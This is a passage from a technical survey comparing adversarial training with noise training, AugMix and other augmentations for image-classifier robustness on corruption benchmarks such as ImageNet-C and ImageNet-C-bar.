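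Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern on video. For each chosen frame, the test takes the surrounding frames, which look nearly the same to people, and scores the model on the one it handles worst. On two video datasets, networks trained against ℓp attacks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points of relative robustness. Training against tiny pixel changes made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but not enough to offset the lost accuracy.

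Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the trend line.

In results from 2025, one model can still be more robust than another on ImageNet-C but less robust on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and sketches. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports average attack success rates, where lower is better. On ImageNet-C, the rate is 19.6% for a BEiTv2-B trained on 1.2 million images and 28.9% for a CLIP model trained on the smaller MetaCLIP set. On ImageNet-R, it is 35.2% for BEiTv2-B and 9.5% for the CLIP model.

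## Comparison with noise training and data augmentation

A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but only 39.2% of the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested scored 29.1% on the corrupted images. Their model trained with noise and stylised images reached 52.6%, which closes a little over a third of the gap between the standard model's accuracy on clean and corrupted images. But some of the methods that do well on ImageNet-C train on images that resemble its corruptions, and their gains shrink on corruptions that look different.

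### Tuned Gaussian noise

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. They left the other half clean, which protects clean accuracy and limits overfitting to one noise level. The best standard deviation σ they found for the noise was about 0.5, which is stronger than any noise in ImageNet-C. Drawing σ from a range of values instead of fixing it gave no benefit and lowered accuracy on corruptions other than noise.

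On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194 (somewhat less after clipping to the valid range). The largest change allowed in adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 6. Noise training therefore uses changes as large as the test corruptions. The changes used in adversarial training are much smaller but cause more errors for their size.

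The noise-trained network reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the network's accuracy without the three noise corruptions is more informative. That was 47.1%, compared with 42.3% for the standard network. Ford and colleagues had found a much weaker effect, but they trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image.

### Adversarial noise training

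Gaussian noise may not be the most useful kind of noise to train on. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a small second network, the noise generator, to produce the noise that does the classifier most harm. The generator turns normally distributed random numbers into noise, and its output is rescaled to a fixed ℓ2 length. Its four layers process each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next. The objective is

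minimise over θ: the maximum over φ of [ the average over (x, y) and over δ from p(φ) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here p(φ) is the noise distribution that the generator produces with weights φ. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker picks a separate perturbation δ for each image. In this method, the attacker picks only the distribution, and the noise is sampled from it at random, so the attacker cannot fit the noise to the edges of the object in a particular image.

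Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the classifier to lower it. In each batch, half the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it. Without the earlier versions, the classifier lost some of its robustness to earlier kinds of noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. Rusak and colleagues also periodically restarted the generator from scratch because it could get stuck on one kind of noise.

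It takes much less of the learned noise than of Gaussian noise to make a standard ResNet-50 misclassify an image. The median noise length needed to cause an error was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 15.7 for learned noise. Adversarial noise training raised these figures to 136.7 and 95.4, while Gaussian noise training raised them only to 74.8 and 31.8.

A second version of the generator can correlate the noise at neighbouring pixels, which produces small blotches and improves accuracy on snow. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s.

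| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Stylised images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise, related pixels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
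| Adversarial noise, related pixels, with stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Searching for the worst noise barely helps on corruptions other than noise, giving 47.0% or 47.7% against 47.1% for plain Gaussian noise. Most of the final result on these corruptions comes from the stylised images. AugMix nearly matches the best combination on them and is more than three points better on clean photographs.

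On the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, where adversarial training lowered accuracy, noise training raised it from 86.9% to 92.4%. Noise training also gave some resistance to attack. Under a very small ℓ∞ attack (radius 0.001), the standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 18.1%, compared with 28.1% when trained with Gaussian noise and 28.6% with adversarial noise. Both were still far below the adversarially trained network's 58.5%.

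### AugMix

AugMix alters training photographs with simple operations such as rotating, shearing, shifting, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarising (inverting the brightest values). It usually builds three random chains of one to three operations and applies each to a separate copy of the photograph. It then averages the three copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. The picture changes in many ways but usually stays recognisable.

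The optional consistency penalty uses the original and two altered versions. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the network gives them, and m is the average of the three, the penalty is

⅓ [ KL(p₀, m) + KL(p₁, m) + KL(p₂, m) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The penalty slows training because the network has to process three images instead of one.

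AugMix combines well with small-radius adversarial training, including the relaxed LPIPS method of Kireev and colleagues. On its own, it gives little protection against fog or snow optimised to fool the classifier.

### Worst-case search over other kinds of change

Several methods keep the idea of training on damaging images but try to avoid the losses in clean accuracy and in fog. AdvProp does this by changing the normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each internal value a to

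γ(a − m)/s + β

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of that value over a batch, and the network learns γ and β. Suppose a value averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones. With equal numbers of both, a shared layer would subtract 2, and clean images at test time would come out too low. AdvProp gives each kind of image its own m, s, γ and β, while both kinds train the same filters. In the CIFAR-10 test by Kireev and colleagues, this preserved accuracy in fog.

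Changing what the attacker may do has a larger effect. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, passed each photograph through an image-processing network, such as one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures, and let the attacker alter that network's weights instead of the pixels:

x′ = c(x; φ + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν‖φᵢ‖₂ for every layer i

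Here c is the image-processing network, φᵢ is its original weights in layer i, and δᵢ is the attacker's change to them. With ν = 0.015, the length of δᵢ is at most 1.5% of the length of φᵢ. PGD searches for the most damaging δ. Each weight affects the whole image, so small changes can shift colours or remove fine detail everywhere. A further check limits changes that would make the image too different from the original.

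The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for ResNet-50s, in per cent, calculated from the published error rates.

| Test images | Standard | AugMix | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 41.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Glass blur | 55.3 | 67.2 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Brightness | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
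| Contrast | 82.8 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

Adversarial augmentation improves accuracy on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, without lowering clean accuracy. Training on worst-case images therefore need not reduce accuracy on fog, and the weakness of ordinary adversarial training must come at least partly from the small pixel changes it searches over. However, the new method loses most of the resistance to those changes, and the network classifies only 5.9% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255.

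Searching for the worst case may also matter less than which changes are used. DeepAugment randomly distorts the same kind of image-processing network with a long list of hand-designed operations. It averaged 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with one distorted copy per photograph and 91.7% with ten, both better than adversarial augmentation alone. Combining all three methods gave 92.2%.

On ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, adding adversarial augmentation to AugMix lowered mCE from 77.1 to 72.2. Adding DeepAugment as well lowered it to 67.4, but clean accuracy fell to 67.3%, compared with 74.9% for the standard network.

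### Training on the spectra of adversarial images

Another approach uses only part of the adversarial image. A Fourier transform represents an image as waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the information about where edges and shapes are. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, 2023) builds training images from the amplitudes of an adversarial image and the phases of the clean one, so the shapes stay in place while the amplitudes keep changing during training.

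They compared ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 for the attacks.

| Training images | Clean | Under PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Adversarial | 82.8 | 44.4 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial amplitudes, clean phases | 89.1 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
| Clean, plus amplitudes from other photographs | 93.8 | 0.6 | 87.4 |

Swapping the amplitudes recovers the 6.3 points that ordinary adversarial training loses on corrupted images, and raises accuracy in fog from 71.0% to 81.7%. But accuracy on corrupted images is only half a point higher than with standard training, and amplitudes taken at random from other photographs work better. The method's main advantage is that it combines this accuracy with resistance to PGD. Tan and colleagues did not report results against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, which the model might resist less well.

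The corruption scores also look unusually high. The paper's standard network reached 75.5% under Gaussian noise, whereas the one tested by Kireev and colleagues reached 47.1%. The scores are useful for comparing methods within the paper, but not for comparing them with results from other papers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a recent direct comparison, adversarial training did better than several popular augmentations. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Their own method starts with heavily blurred images and sharpens them over the first fifth of training, but still includes some blurred images later. The accuracies below are percentages calculated from their error rates.

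| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 75.4 |
| CutMix | 95.9 | 71.1 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 81.0 |
| RandAugment | 95.0 | 81.2 |
| AutoAugment | 95.2 | 81.8 |
| Gradual sharpening | 93.4 | 82.4 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.8 | 83.7 |
| RandAugment with gradual sharpening | 93.9 | 85.4 |

The adversarially trained network's scores are close to the 93.6% and 83.4% that Kireev and colleagues found at their best ℓ2 radius. It does better than four augmentations designed mainly to improve clean accuracy, but other augmentations can do better. The Wide ResNet that Yin and colleagues trained with a modified AutoAugment reached 86.1%.

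Methods designed for corruptions are much further ahead on CIFAR-10. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) added a million computer-generated images to the training pool and repainted some pictures in the style of paintings. The repainting adjusts a photograph's features inside a neural network to match the average and spread of the painting's features. They combined this with noise, random erasing and TrivialAugment, which applies a single random operation to each picture. Their best network classified 97.0% of clean images and 93.5% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly. The CIFAR-10-C result is eight points above that of the best ℓ2-trained Wide ResNet of Kireev and colleagues, a larger network.

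Progress with the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C is less clear. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) change the filters in the network's first layer early in training. They keep the half whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replace the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of that half. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, and to 46.3% with strong augmentation. Both results are below the 49.4% that training with tuned Gaussian noise reached in 2020, although the new method does not use noise as directly.

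The ordinary training recipe also made a large difference in their results. Replacing the older recipe with modern augmentation and optimisation, without adding their method, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7% and lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 66.5. An adversarially trained network that beats only the older baseline may therefore still be a poor choice.

### Measuring the overlap with the test corruptions

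Researchers usually remove the exact test corruptions from their training augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this may not be enough. They trained each CIFAR-10 network on overlaid copies of photographs altered by one type of operation, then tested it on motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating helped a lot, while colour operations did not. Although none of these operations is a blur, several shifted copies of a photograph look like one when overlaid.

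To measure such similarities, they first described each image operation t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a network:

f(t) = the average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the list of values in that layer. The network was trained with only the default cropping and mirroring, so its features did not depend on the augmentations under study. Two operations are similar if their average effects are close, even if their code has nothing in common.

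An augmentation method produces many different operations, so there are several ways to define its distance from a corruption. Mintun and colleagues used the closest one, which they call the minimal sample distance:

distance = the minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖₂

where f̄(c) is the average effect of corruption c. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a method's operations have the effect +2 on a single feature, the other half have −2, and the corruption has +2. The average effect of the method is 0, which is 2 away from the corruption, but the closest operation matches it exactly.

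The augmentation most similar to a corruption is the better predictor of error on that corruption because networks learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled something in their training. Adding solarising, which creates bright pixels, brought the training images closer to impulse noise and reduced errors on it. But the measure predicted errors under brightness changes poorly and did not explain how AutoAugment performed on fog.

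### Building ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture. They combined these into many candidate test sets and measured how far each corruption moved a set from ImageNet-C in their feature space. The ten corruptions that moved a set furthest became ImageNet-C-bar. They include a checkerboard of blanked squares, bright sparkles, ripples of refracted light and several unusual kinds of noise.

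Each corruption has five severities, chosen so that a standard network makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions using only networks with default augmentation and fixed the selection before looking at results for other methods, so they did not pick corruptions to make any particular method fail.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50s in per cent and their gain over standard training in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image. All corruptions were applied in memory, so the scores differ from those on the published JPEG files.

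| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.9 | 42.3 | | |
| AutoAugment | 45.0 | 44.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 47.6 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 51.2 | 46.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 49.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
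| DeepAugment with AugMix | 59.0 | 51.7 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. Between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-C-bar, AugMix's gain falls from 15.9 points to 11.1 and Patch Gaussian's from 10.0 to 3.3. Methods that produce a wide variety of images generally keep more of their gain than those that add one kind of noise.

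Even the remaining gains can depend on a single corruption. Adversarial noise training raises accuracy on "blue noise", a high-frequency noise, by almost 33 points. Its average gain is 3.8 points across all ten corruptions, but only about 0.6 without blue noise. It lowers accuracy on the checkerboard and on brown noise, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Adversarial training has similarly uneven effects on ImageNet-C.

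Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from large training sets. Three did two to three points better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did equally well on both, and one did a point worse, so ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test.

### Newer methods on the dissimilar corruptions

The later studies confirm that rankings depend on the test set. Siedel and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

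| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Random erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| Generated and stylised images with TrivialAugment | 91.4 | 86.1 |

Random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of each training image, gains barely one point on CIFAR-10-C and almost eight on CIFAR-10-C-bar. It probably gains more on CIFAR-10-C-bar because that set includes lines and checkerboards that also hide parts of the image. A set of dissimilar corruptions reveals when training augmentations overlap with the original benchmark, but it is no more neutral than the original.

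Siedel and colleagues' best network is 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10-C-bar, so part of its advantage is specific to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It is still far more accurate than the standard network on both benchmarks.

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding it to AugMix improved mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but worsened it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4. The modern training recipe lowered mCE more on ImageNet-C-bar (13.3 points) than on ImageNet-C (10.2 points).

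### What a fair comparison requires

Adversarial training doesn't need a list of image operations, so researchers can't accidentally include one that resembles fog or blur. The test corruptions can influence training only if researchers use them to choose the perturbation radius.

Augmentation methods vary in how much they have in common with the test:

- Rusak and colleagues point out that AugMix's posterising looks like JPEG compression. AugMix also keeps an operation that evens out the colour values, and this changes contrast.
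- Raj and colleagues see no conflict between their blurred training images and CIFAR-10-C, because Gaussian blur is not among the 15 test corruptions. But defocus blur is, and it looks similar.
- Calian and colleagues tried to reproduce nine of the test corruptions by adjusting their image-processing networks, and could imitate most of them well.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, train on the test corruptions at severity 3, producing a separate network for each corruption and testing it on that corruption. They report an mCE about ten points lower than AugMix's on ImageNet-C, but AugMix uses one network for all corruptions and is not trained on any of them. The comparison therefore cannot show which method handles unfamiliar corruptions better.

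The similarity between AugMix's augmentations and some test corruptions does not fully explain its advantage over adversarial training. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, AugMix with its consistency penalty gained 11.8 points on corrupted images, while ℓ2 adversarial training gained 0.9. If AugMix kept only 60% of that gain on dissimilar corruptions, as it did on the full ImageNet, it would still gain about seven points. On CIFAR-10, AugMix gained 11.1 points on dissimilar corruptions, more than the 8.8 points that ℓ2 adversarial training gained on the usual ones. These comparisons are only rough because they combine results from different networks.

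The main comparisons by Mintun, Siedel and Yang and their colleagues do not include a network trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, so they do not test adversarial training directly. The closest method they tested is adversarial noise training, which searches over noise distributions instead of perturbations of individual images. Judging by the frequency experiments, an adversarially trained network would probably do well on blue noise and poorly on brown noise, so its average could depend heavily on how many corruptions of each kind the set contains.

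Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning a method on one group of corruptions and testing it on another that looks different. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C resemble the 15 in the test, so they do not serve this purpose. Overlap is useful to a developer who knows what conditions a camera will face, since training images that look like the expected rain or motion blur are likely to help. It is a problem only when someone treats the resulting score as evidence about corruptions that nobody anticipated.
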